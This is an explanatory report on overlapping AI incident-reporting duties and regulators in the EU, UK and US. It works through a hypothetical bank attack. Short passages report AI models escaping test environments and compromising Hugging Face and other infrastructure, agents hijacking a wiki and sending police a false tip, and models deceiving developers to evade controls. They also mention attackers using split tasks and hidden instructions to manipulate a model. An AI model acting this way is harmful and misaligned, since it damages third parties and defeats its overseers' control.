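# Duplicate reporting and overlapping jurisdiction between new AI security bodies and existing regulators

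## What kinds of public body are involved, and what counts as duplication?

Since 2023 several governments have created public bodies for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some test AI models and advise ministers; others enforce new AI laws. Older bodies already did related work. Computer emergency teams help firms that hackers have attacked, data protection authorities police the use of personal information, and sector supervisors regulate single industries, such as banking, medicines or energy. If an AI assistant inside a bank leaks customers' records, all of these bodies may become involved.

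The bank may then have to describe one event to several authorities, on different forms and by different deadlines, and may have to answer to more than one of them for the same conduct. There are also worrying events that nobody has to report to any authority. Most of the complaints about repeated reporting come from cybersecurity, where firms have faced many reporting rules for years. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, held panels with regulated industries, and several participants said that reporting to multiple agencies leaves them less time to deal with the incident itself (*Cybersecurity Regulations*, 2026).

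### Who does what

Public bodies in this field do four kinds of work: they test AI systems and advise governments on the findings, receive incident reports and help contain the damage, make binding rules, and enforce rules by inspecting firms, giving orders and imposing fines. In older industries, one agency often does several of these. The US road safety agency, for example, crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national standards. The Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), contrasts this with AI, where a small office with no such powers does much of the government testing.

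A firm must obey the EU AI Office, a banking supervisor and a data protection authority, each within its own remit. It can refuse requests from the British and American AI institutes and, in most cases, from a national cyber incident team.

The UK AI Security Institute tests AI systems and gives advice. Its founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, argued that developers' own safety research had no common standard, and that only governments could run tests that depend on very sensitive national security knowledge. Evidence from the institute's tests would then inform policy and regulation. In February 2025 the government gave the institute its current name and focused it more on security, including AI-assisted cyber attacks. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced the change in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver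 Plan for Change*, which also described the National Cyber Security Centre as the country's technical authority for cyber security, "including AI". The AI Security Institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government.

The institute sees models before their release because developers agree to show them, and that access can stop. In September 2026 it published a letter saying that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, a model from the company Anthropic. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* cited reports from that month that the White House had asked Anthropic and its rival OpenAI to keep new models from British testers until a US review was complete. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported that testing had resumed by 12 October.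 The institute had no power of its own to order any company to hand over a model.

Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), following an executive order of late September 2026 that told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", which TechRadar covered in *'Yes, we will make that change'*. Its tasks, listed on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include writing guidelines, helping with voluntary standards, making voluntary agreements with developers, and testing for dangers such as cyber attacks and chemical weapons. They do not include making or enforcing rules.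 The center has signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

The center is also small. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that it had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. It may still have indirect influence, since its advice can matter a good deal if it reaches people with powers. It has a part in the US government's framework for testing models before release, and CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report that three of its senior officials were to move there.

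The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, also tests models, but it can act on the results. Under the EU AI Act, the Union's general law on AI, only the Commission enforces the duties on companies that make general-purpose AI models, which are usable for many tasks and built into many products. The AI Office does this work for the Commission. It can demand documents, evaluate models and require changes, and the Commission can fine companies. The Office also receives reports of serious incidents from the makers of models that pose what the Act calls "systemic risk". It therefore takes part in nearly every kind of work described above, but only for one class of company.

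A computer security incident response team (CSIRT), which some countries call a computer emergency response team (CERT), receives reports of cyber incidents and helps to contain them. Firms are more likely to call early if they do not expect the same people to fine them. The EU therefore treats penalizing weak security as a separate task, even where one agency does both. The nearest American equivalent is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Participants in a GAO panel on cybersecurity rules praised its free guidance, tools and risk assessments. But a 2022 law also provides for CISA to subpoena firms that fail to report.

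A banking supervisor has much broader powers over far fewer firms. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Federal Reserve divide the job. Each writes rules, examines banks, penalises them and requires notice of serious computer incidents. A supervisor can tell a bank to stop using an AI assistant, but it has much less power over the company that built it.

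A data protection authority has authority over firms in almost any industry if they handle personal data. In the EU, it receives notices of data breaches and can order a firm to stop handling data unlawfully. Italy's authority issued such an order against OpenAI in March 2023, when no AI law was in force, and the company withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about four weeks.

### Fragmentation, overlap, duplication, conflict and gap

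*Fragmentation, Overlap, and Duplication* (2015), GAO's guide for auditors and policymakers, defines each of the three terms in its title, although people often use "duplication" for any area of government where many bodies work. The table adds two terms that the guide does not define, conflict and gap.

| Term | Meaning | Example with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fragmentation | More than one agency works in the same broad area of need, and there is room to improve the service | Britain's AI Security Institute, National Cyber Security Centre and Home Office all work on security threats from AI |
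| Overlap | Agencies have similar goals, use similar activities to reach them, or serve similar people | The institute and the Centre both study how attackers could use AI to break into computers |
| Duplication | Two or more agencies do the same thing, or provide the same service, for the same people | Two agencies each make a bank send them the same account of how its AI assistant leaked records |
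| Conflict | One firm cannot meet two duties together, or can do so only by defeating the purpose of one | A data protection authority orders a firm to delete chat logs that an AI regulator has told it to keep |
| Gap | No body has a duty to receive, assess or act on an event | A model evades its maker's controls and hurts nobody, in a country where firms report only actual harm |

GAO treats fragmentation and overlap as possible early signs of duplication, not as waste in themselves. GAO's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) repeats that several agencies can properly work in one area if the task is large or complex. It also lists what tends to go wrong when nobody manages the arrangement: poor information about which programmes work, higher costs, obstacles for the public and more fraud.

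Claims about duplication need care because rules are much easier to count than reports. For its July 2026 review, GAO looked for federal cybersecurity regulations with the same type of reporting requirement and called these "potentially" duplicative or conflicting. It acknowledged that sorting them took judgement and that others might not reproduce the results exactly. The number of rules can also differ from the number of reports. The three bank supervisors each have their own version of a joint rule on computer-incident notification, but a bank notifies only its own supervisor, so the three regulations require only one report from it.

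"Conflicting" can also mean several things in this debate. US officials and auditors apply it to differences in definitions, deadlines and the contents of reports. These differences cost money and cause mistakes, but a firm that meets the shorter of two deadlines has met both. It is harder to comply with both an order to keep logs and an order to delete them, and extra staff would not help.

### Duplicate reporting and shared jurisdiction

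Duplicate reporting means that a firm sends the same facts twice, while overlapping jurisdiction means that two bodies may judge the same conduct. A firm can face either one without the other, though people tend to confuse the two.

Suppose a criminal breaks into a bank through its AI assistant, and the bank reports the attack to both its supervisor and the national CSIRT. This is duplicate reporting, but only the supervisor decides whether the bank's security was good enough. The CSIRT uses the report to help and warn others. Now suppose the bank uses an AI system to decide who gets a loan, and the system works as intended. The supervisor may ask whether the lending is sound and fair, while the data protection authority asks whether the bank may use personal data in this way. Both have jurisdiction, although there is no incident to report.

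The two cases need different remedies. A shared form would save the bank in the first case some work, but it would not help the bank in the second, which needs to know whether the two authorities will reach compatible answers.

### The parts of a reporting duty

Any reporting duty has to specify who must report, what event triggers the duty, how long the firm has to report, what the report contains, who receives it, and what the recipient may do with it. Two duties can match on some of these points and differ on others.

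Who should report AI incidents is still being debated. In October 2026, British ministers said they were looking at the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses in connection with a cybersecurity bill then before the House of Lords. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body on AI and society, objected that a reporting duty might apply only to "victims", the operators of essential services, and not to AI companies. Her comments appear in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

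The trigger is the legal definition of the event that a firm must report. In 2023 the US Department of Homeland Security proposed a model definition for federal cyber rules. It would cover incidents still under investigation but exclude data breaches where adequate encryption protected the data, according to the law firm Skadden's *Federal Report Proposes Harmonization of Divergent Cyber Incident Reporting Regimes* (2023).

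The department proposed that companies report most incidents within 72 hours of when a company "reasonably believes" that a reportable incident has occurred. The starting point can matter more than the length of the deadline. If the clock started with the attack, a firm could miss the deadline before it noticed anything. If it started only once the firm was certain, a slow investigation would give the firm more time to report.

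The contents of AI incident reports vary a great deal. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the European Commission's draft template with two proposed frameworks. The Commission's draft identifies the product by details such as its serial number and software version, and leaves the definitive cause to a later report. The framework from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that researches public policy, includes questions from the outset about whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and whether people relied on it too much or misused it. The Commission's draft also has a field for the end of the incident but doesn't define it, so one firm could enter the day it fixed the system and another the day the harm stopped. Sidhu and colleagues attribute such differences to a lack of agreement on what reports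 are for, as some people want enough detail to find the cause and others want only a signal that a case deserves investigation.

How a firm feels about reporting depends on who receives the report and what powers they have. A data protection authority can open an inquiry in response to a breach notice, whereas US law generally bars government bodies from taking enforcement action based on information obtained solely through a report to CISA. The same report may therefore be a request for help when sent to CISA but an admission when sent to a data protection authority.

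### Why AI incidents fit older categories badly

Cyber reporting rules developed around attackers who break into systems, but some AI incidents have no attacker. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes two such cases. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a combination of its models had escaped from a test environment and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that some of its models had compromised the infrastructure of three organisations. It had misunderstood its evaluation partner, and the test environment turned out to have a route to the internet. Ordinary cyber rules could well apply to the intrusion at Hugging Face, but for OpenAI the incident was a test that went wrong, with no criminal to look for. Other AI incidents involve no intrusion at all.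 The Associated Press describes an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little human prompting, that sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide.

Near misses are a second difficulty. Sidhu and colleagues divide existing definitions of an AI incident into those that require actual harm and those that also include events that could have caused it. The OECD's definition requires actual harm, meaning that AI must lead to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. The EU AI Act defines "serious incident" in much the same way. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, accepts a "near harm event" as well as actual harm.

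California's law on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, mixes the two approaches. Three of its four kinds of "critical safety incident" involve death, injury or other harm. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. New York has adopted the same definition, replacing an earlier version that required death or serious injury to 100 people or a billion dollars of damage.

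Whether an incident counts can depend on how the definition is worded. The Hugging Face break-in easily fits the database's definition. Whether it fits the OECD's depends largely on whether it counts as harm to property or a breach of legally protected rights. Under California's fourth category, lawyers could dispute whether the models deceived OpenAI and whether the test was meant to draw out such conduct.

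Industries with long experience of serious accidents routinely collect near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. A definition of incidents that includes near misses could help reveal small events that add up to a serious harm no single report would show, though it would also burden firms and the officials who must read the reports. That burden seems tolerable if only a handful of frontier developers must report near misses, and much worse if the duty extends to every business with a chatbot.

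A third difficulty is that a model's maker and its user see different parts of the same event. The bank with the leaking assistant hears from angry customers, but may be unable to tell why the model behaved as it did. The maker may have noticed odd outputs across many clients without knowing that any of them led to harm. Cloud providers and developers of intermediate software can hold other information about the event. Sidhu and colleagues conclude that no single company can see every sign of harm. They also cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitoring software, reported 38.3% of the incidents, so automatic monitoring does not close the gap.

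This also makes incidents hard to count. If one faulty model malfunctions in a thousand products, the authorities might record one incident or a thousand, and Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open question. The model's maker could file one report while each of its customers reports the same fault to a different body under a different name.

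## How can one AI incident in the European Union have to be reported several times?

The European Union has separate laws on banks' computer systems, essential services, personal data, digital products and AI, each with its own duty to report incidents, rather than one general reporting law. If an incident involves several of these subjects, several duties can apply at once.

Suppose a bank in the euro area builds an AI system that decides who gets a loan, using a general-purpose model from another firm, the model company. Attackers find a flaw in the bank's mobile app, use it to reach the credit system, copy customers' records and tamper with the data the system relies on. For some weeks the system refuses loans to people who should have got them.

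### Six duties for one attack

Four of the laws deal with data and computer security. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers financial firms, and the NIS2 Directive covers operators of essential and important services. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data. The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that connect to a network or another device. Its reporting duty, the newest of the four, took effect on 11 September 2026 and also applies to products already on the market, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026).

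The AI Act has two reporting duties. Article 73 (full text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*) covers "high-risk" AI systems, and National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* lists credit scoring among them. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, and the example assumes that the model company's product is one. Article 55 sets no fixed deadlines, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which model companies can sign to help show that they comply, adds them.

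The table gives each duty before any exemption.

| Law | Trigger | Clock | Recipient | Who reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident with a high-risk AI system: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of EU-law duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days from awareness at most; 10 days for a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement" | The market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act nationally, in each country where the incident occurred | The system's provider, here the bank |
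| AI Act, Article 55, and the Code of Practice | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The EU AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | The model company |
| DORA | A major incident affecting a financial firm's computer systems | 4 hours after the firm classifies it as major, and within 24 hours of awareness; an intermediate report 72 hours after that notice; a final report a month later | The financial supervisor | The bank |
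| NIS2 | A significant incident at an essential or important service | 24 hours for an early warning; 72 hours for a notification; a final report a month later | The national CSIRT or another competent authority | The service's operator |
| GDPR | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people's rights at risk | 72 hours from awareness | The data protection authority | The company that decides how to use the data, here the bank |
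| Cyber Resilience Act | A flaw in a digital product that attackers are exploiting, or a severe incident affecting the product's security | 24 hours for an early warning; 72 hours for a notification; a final report 14 days after a fix exists for a flaw, or a month after the notification for an incident | A CSIRT and ENISA, the EU cybersecurity agency, through one platform | The product's manufacturer, here the bank for its app |

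Suppose the bank's staff notice the attack at 9 a.m. on a Monday and classify it as major at 3 p.m. The DORA notice is due by 7 p.m. that day, and the Cyber Resilience Act's early warning is due by 9 a.m. on Tuesday. The GDPR notice and the Cyber Resilience Act's fuller notification about the app are both due by 9 a.m. on Thursday, and DORA's intermediate report is due that evening. If the model company also learns on Monday that its model played a part in a serious cybersecurity breach, it has until Saturday to report under the Code. An Article 73 report could wait two weeks.

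The deadlines also start at different times. DORA's four-hour deadline starts when the bank decides the incident is major, and the GDPR's 72-hour deadline starts when the bank learns of the data breach. The bank might discover the refused loans much later, when customers complain or an auditor checks old decisions, so the Article 73 deadline for those refusals could start after most of the others have passed.

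### Which duties fall away

Adding up the rows of the table gives too many reports. Banking is one of the NIS2 sectors, so general guides to EU reporting often list both a NIS2 duty and a DORA duty, as the law firm Taylor Wessing does in its guide for organisations of all kinds. A bank that adds up such a list will count one report too many.

DORA takes priority over NIS2 for banks. Article 4 of NIS2 gives precedence to sector-specific laws if their requirements are at least equivalent, and Article 1 of DORA gives DORA that status for financial firms. A bank reports to its financial supervisor, which passes details on to the cyber authorities. A member state can also require banks to send the report to the CSIRT, but they use the DORA form and do not have to write a new report.

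NIS2 may still apply to another company in the chain. If the bank rents computing power and the attack seriously disrupts the cloud provider's service, the provider may have to file its own NIS2 report.

The Article 73 report is not due yet because of the AI omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act. The European Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026, and the Council, which represents member states' governments, approved it on 29 June. The official text, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), has been in force since 27 July. It postponed the main rules for credit scoring and similar uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products that already have EU safety rules to 2 August 2028.

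Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, because it is in a different chapter from the rules that the omnibus postponed. But it has very little to apply to. The postponed rules include those that classify credit scoring as high-risk. Under Article 111, the Act will also cover high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

The bank therefore does not have to file an Article 73 report for a credit system it runs today, and it may never have to if it leaves the design unchanged. Few banks will do that for long, because model companies often release new versions. Lawyers will probably argue about whether replacing the underlying model is a significant design change.

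A bank that introduces a new credit system after 2 December 2027 will face Article 73 in full, apart from the relief in paragraph 9. For uses such as credit scoring, that paragraph requires firms that already report under an EU law with equivalent duties to report only breaches of the duties that protect fundamental rights, and they can leave out the other three kinds of serious incident. The Act does not list the equivalent laws. DORA is the obvious candidate for a bank, but it deals with the security of computer systems, and a court could doubt whether that is equivalent to a duty about harm to people.

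In this example, the clause removes almost none of the bank's reporting duties. The bank leaked personal data and turned down applicants who qualified, but it caused no deaths and disrupted no critical infrastructure. If either event is a serious incident at all, it is most likely as a breach of fundamental-rights duties, which the clause still requires the bank to report.

Whether the refusals count also depends on the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73. Latham & Watkins (2025), a law firm, explains that under the draft an indirect cause is enough, with a refused loan as an example. In *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025), the law firm A&O Shearman writes that rights breaches must be large in scale to count. On that reading, ten wrong refusals would probably not be reportable, but ten thousand probably would.

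Article 74(6) of the AI Act, also on artificialintelligenceact.eu, normally makes the national financial supervisor, rather than a new AI regulator, the authority for high-risk systems that banks provide or use in their financial services. A government can choose another body if it ensures coordination. If it keeps the default, the bank would send its Article 73 report to the institution that already has its DORA report, on a different form and perhaps to a different department.

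A bank that lends across borders might still have to report an incident more than once, because Article 73 requires reports to the authorities of the countries where the incident occurred. If it wrongly refused loans to customers in three countries, it might have to file three reports, whereas under the GDPR it would normally notify one lead data protection authority. If the refusals harm people in enough countries to count as a "widespread infringement", the bank may also have two days to report instead of 15.

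The Cyber Resilience Act applies in this example because the attackers got in through a flaw in the bank's app. Mondaq's *Connected Devices And Software* (2026) gives mobile banking apps as an example of the software the Act covers. If the attackers had used an employee's stolen password instead, the bank would probably not have to report under this law. DORA exempts the bank from reporting to a CSIRT under NIS2, but the bank must still report to a CSIRT under the Cyber Resilience Act.

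In December 2026, the six duties result in four reports. The bank must file three, under DORA, the GDPR and the Cyber Resilience Act, and the model company must file one under Article 55. Without the flaw in the app, the bank would have to file only two. With a new credit system after December 2027, it would have to file one more, or several more if it lends abroad.

The bank's three duties mean at least seven filings, because DORA and the Cyber Resilience Act each require a first notice, a fuller one and a final report. The bank must also tell affected customers if the leak puts them at high risk. A separate Commission proposal would let firms file many of these reports through a single entry point, but Taylor Wessing's list of the laws it covers does not include the AI Act.

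### Do the reports ask for different facts?

All four reports cover what happened, when, who was harmed and what the company has done about it, but the other details differ more. DORA's form covers the effects on the bank's business, including the clients and transactions affected, how long services were down and what the attack cost. The GDPR notice covers roughly how many people are in the stolen records, what kinds of data the attackers took and the likely consequences. The Cyber Resilience Act's early warning has to name the EU countries where the product is available, as Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers* points out, and the later reports describe the flaw and the fix. Under the Code, the model company has to explain how its model contributed to the harm and what evidence it has for that.

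Of the reports due today, only the DORA one is likely to cover the refused loans, and then only as an effect of the attack. If there had been no attack or leak, and the system had rejected good applicants because of poor training data, DORA, the GDPR's breach rule and the Cyber Resilience Act would require no report. Article 73 would then be the bank's only reporting duty of the six. In the original example, the Article 73 report would mostly repeat what had already been reported about the leak, but it could be the only official notice of the refusals.

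Article 73 can also lead to one authority being told about the same incident twice. When a market surveillance authority receives a report of a fundamental-rights breach, it has to inform the national bodies that protect those rights. In countries where the data protection authority is one of these bodies, it would hear about the leak from the bank within three days and again from the financial supervisor some weeks later. The second notice adds little work for the bank and may contain new information about the loans.

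The omnibus is also meant to limit repeated requests for documents, a related burden. Bodies that protect fundamental rights are to ask the market surveillance authority for a firm's AI Act documents, and that authority obtains them from the firm if necessary. But these bodies keep any power they have under other laws to ask the firm directly, so the bank may still get two requests.

Article 55 does not require the bank to tell the model company that its model was part of the attack. Under the GDPR, however, if the model company handles customers' records on the bank's behalf and finds a breach, it must tell the bank, which then decides whether to notify the authority.

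Companies have begun to use the Article 55 channel. OpenAI filed a report after its AI agents took over a German wiki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Outside researchers, not OpenAI or the AI Office, had found the takeover. The Commission has a template for such reports. Filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November 2026 the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

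The duties in Article 55 begin when a company puts its model on the EU market, as the bank's supplier has done. This condition matters for the July break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was an internal one that it had never released. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider that incident reportable anyway, but warn that future ones may not be.

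### The Commission, the European Central Bank and banks' models

Soon after negotiators agreed on the AI Act, some policy insiders predicted that regulators would fight over who supervises banks, according to *Europe's new AI Act threatens supervisory 'chaos' for banks*, an article on the trade site Risk.net. The European Central Bank (ECB) already oversees banks' use of AI when it supervises model risk, the danger that a bank relies on a faulty model. The Act would add regulators purely for AI, and one policy-maker thought the Commission's new role could conflict with the ECB's rules.

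When a bank builds its own credit system, the AI Act largely settles which authority is responsible for what. The national financial supervisor normally applies the Act to the bank. The Commission has exclusive power over the general-purpose model on which the system is built, but not over the system itself.

The omnibus could have changed that, because it widened the AI Office's exclusive powers over finished AI systems. The Office now supervises a system if the same company or corporate group made the general-purpose model it runs on. It also supervises AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. In both cases it can inspect premises, order companies to comply and fine them, with further penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. But the omnibus makes an exception for systems that financial institutions provide, for which the financial supervisor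 is the AI Act authority.

Two supervisors may still examine the same credit model at a large bank. The ECB directly supervises the biggest euro-area banks for financial soundness, while the AI Act authority is a national body. The ECB would examine whether the model predicts defaults well, and the national body whether it treats applicants lawfully. Under the Act, the national body must pass on findings that may matter to the ECB. The two could still disagree, for instance if making the model fairer also made its predictions less reliable. A recital in the omnibus calls for authorities to avoid overlaps and divergent enforcement, but it includes no procedure for settling such a disagreement.

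The complaint is much stronger when a bank buys the system. The exception covers AI systems "provided by" financial institutions, and a bank that buys a finished product is normally its user ("deployer" in the Act's terms) rather than its provider. If the model company sells the bank a credit tool that runs on the company's own model, the AI Office supervises the company for both the model and the tool, while the national financial supervisor remains responsible for the bank's use of the tool. The Commission then has a direct say over a model that the bank's own supervisors also examine.

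The reports would also take a different route. Once the high-risk rules apply, the model company would report a serious incident with the tool to the AI Office, which would pass the information to the authority in the country where the company, or its legal representative in the EU, is situated. That could be Ireland even if the bank and its customers are in Spain. The Spanish supervisor would depend on the bank's reports. Article 26 of the Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to tell the provider first and then the authorities. One faulty tool would therefore lead to two reports under the same Act.

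If the Spanish supervisor suspected that the model company had broken the Act, it could ask the AI Office to investigate. The AI Office would have up to four months to say whether it intended to act. During that time the bank could keep turning away good customers, unless the supervisor used its banking powers to make it stop using the tool.

### The unfinished guidelines

The Act required the European Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft that September and took comments until 7 November. In late July 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* still described the final version as unpublished, and the Commission does not appear to have published it by early December. The draft covers only high-risk systems, as the law firm Freshfields notes, so it does not help with Article 55.

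Spain's AI supervisor has written its own guide to reporting serious incidents, described in Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides To Support Compliance*. If other countries do the same before the Commission finishes its guidance, a bank with customers in several of them could have to work with different interpretations of the same article.

Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, object that the draft assumes a single AI system, a single occurrence and a simple chain from cause to harm. They point to pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to one another and pushed prices up without any explicit agreement. They also cite a cyberattack that Anthropic reported in November 2025. The attackers had split the work into harmless-looking tasks for Anthropic's model, so no single event would clearly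 be reportable under the draft.

The attack on the bank could easily have several causes of this kind. The attackers may have used their own AI agents. The bank's system may have relied on a score from a credit agency's AI, and the general-purpose model may have followed instructions that the attackers hid in a document. Each company could examine its own system and conclude in good faith that the real cause lay elsewhere.

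The Act is somewhat broader than the critics' account of the draft. A provider has to report once a causal link is reasonably likely, and the definition of a serious incident includes indirect causes. But the definition refers to a malfunction of "an AI system", in the singular, while the OECD's definition, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, covers a "series of events" and "one or more AI systems". The Commission wants to align its regime with the OECD's where it can, so it could borrow that wording for the final guidance. The guidance would not be legally binding, however, and could not change the Act.

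Closing this gap would probably mean more duplicate reports, since every company whose AI contributed to the harm would have to file one. The extra reports seem worth accepting for a fuller account of the harm, but they would make the shared part of the forms more important.

Fernández Ashman and colleagues also want a way for users, researchers and whistleblowers to report incidents, which the draft does not provide. The Act does let people complain to a market surveillance authority, and the AI Office can act on complaints about the systems it supervises. This may not help the bank's customers much, because someone who has been refused a loan cannot easily tell that thousands of other people got the same wrong answer.

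## How do federal cyber rules and state AI laws add up in the United States?

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU AI Act. Companies face cybersecurity rules that dozens of federal agencies wrote for their own industries and contractors, and since January 2026 they have also faced state laws on frontier AI. The duties in California's and New York's AI laws apply in addition to those under other laws, so a developer that has reported a break-in to a federal agency must still report it to the state if the event meets the state's definition of a reportable incident.

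### Counting the cyber rules

GAO published the most recent count of the federal cyber rules in July 2026. In December 2025 its staff searched the electronic Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of agency rules, for ten phrases such as "cyber incident reporting" and "operational technology security". They also drew on a 2023 Department of Homeland Security report and on public comments to the White House's cyber office. They then read each rule and recorded whether it requires private firms to send a federal agency incident reports, technical information such as security plans, or the results of reviews or audits.

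One count lists 117 regulations from 37 agencies. Eighty of them impose reporting duties, at least 125 in total. Forty-eight regulations require incident reports, 52 require plans and technical information, and 25 require audits or reviews. The incident rules are spread unevenly across sectors, with 15 in financial services, 11 in transport, two in energy and none in food and agriculture.

GAO called these duties only "potentially" duplicative because it did not test whether any one firm had sent the same facts twice. GAO's one-page summary reports that 80 of the 117 regulations had the same kind of reporting requirement as another regulation. This figure does not show that the rules repeat each other, because there are only three kinds, with dozens of rules in each, and any rule with a reporting duty is bound to share its kind with others.

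No single firm comes under all 15 financial rules. They include three versions of the bank supervisors' joint rule, one rule from the supervisor of credit unions, and four from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives markets. A national bank would come under two rules from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and one from the Treasury, and its parent company under one from the Federal Reserve. The group would therefore come under four rules, or a few more if it also deals in securities. In transport, GAO writes that firms must comply with as many as seven rules on security plans and similar documents. One is a set of safety standards for a single high-speed railway in Texas, and others apply to ports, aircraft or pipelines.

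GAO's count also leaves out documents that a firm must produce only when a regulator asks for them, statutory requirements that a regulation merely refers to, and state rules. GAO describes its results as a starting point for harmonising the rules, and they are better suited to that than to measuring how much paperwork a firm has.

Government contracts are a more convincing example of repeated reporting. GAO lists five departments (Commerce, Defense, Education, State and Transportation) whose contract rules require technology suppliers to document completed security reviews or audits. A company that sells to several of them may have to send each one similar information, because they all want to know whether its systems are secure. This can happen to an AI developer even if nothing has gone wrong.

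In a 2023 report, the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 cyber incident reporting requirements in force across 22 agencies. The comparable GAO figure is 48 incident regulations from 27 agencies, not the 117 or the 125. The small difference does not show that the burden grew, because the department counted individual requirements while GAO mostly counted parts of the Code of Federal Regulations. The two counts are also not independent, because GAO used the department's report to find rules.

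The Internet Security Alliance, an industry body, estimates duplication at 76%. GAO's "about 70 percent" is the share of regulations with any of the three reporting duties, so the two figures are not comparable. The Alliance's figure also deserves less weight than either government count because it comes from an automated analysis by a group whose members would benefit from fewer rules.

Nobody has yet done much to reduce these numbers. Federal law makes the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director responsible for coordinating cyber regulation, but the office did not answer the questions that GAO first sent it in September 2025. A forum where regulators could compare their cyber rules has been inactive since late 2024. The White House promised in March 2026 to streamline cyber regulation, but by July it had not released a plan.

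### The rule that is still to come

The broadest federal reporting duty is not yet in force. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022 and left CISA to write the detailed rule. Under CISA's 2024 proposal, a company would have to report a serious cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred. It would have to report a ransom payment within 24 hours, even if the attack itself was too small to report. Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) cites CISA's estimate that about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors would have to comply.

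The rule would cover any company in those sectors that is too big to count as a small business. It would also cover some organisations, such as hospitals and communications providers, whatever their size. Information technology is one of the sectors, so a large AI developer could expect to be covered. Covered organisations would have to report only "substantial" incidents. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) explains that these include incidents that cause a substantial loss of confidentiality or a significant disruption to operations.

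The law required a final rule by October 2025. CISA missed that deadline and then its own targets of May and September 2026. In June 2026 it held four days of meetings, with more than 1,200 participants according to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026). It sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reported that the rule was still under review on 11 November, and it does not appear to have been published by early December. National Law Review expects it to take effect in early 2027. CISA released a more detailed reporting form on 9 November, but the form is voluntary for private companies.

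The final version may cover fewer firms. Industry has complained about the proposal's scope, cost and overlap with existing duties, and CISA has said it is considering those comments.

The estimate of who must comply is a better guide to duplication than a count of regulations because it counts firms. Infosecurity Magazine's *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026) reports that the estimated 316,000 include 72,000 defence contractors and subcontractors that already report cyber incidents to the Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) under a clause in their contracts. That is 23% of the total. The clause already gives them 72 hours to report, and CIRCIA would require a second report on much the same event within the same time, unless they can use the planned exception for firms that have already sent a similar report to another agency.

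### Three state laws with one definition

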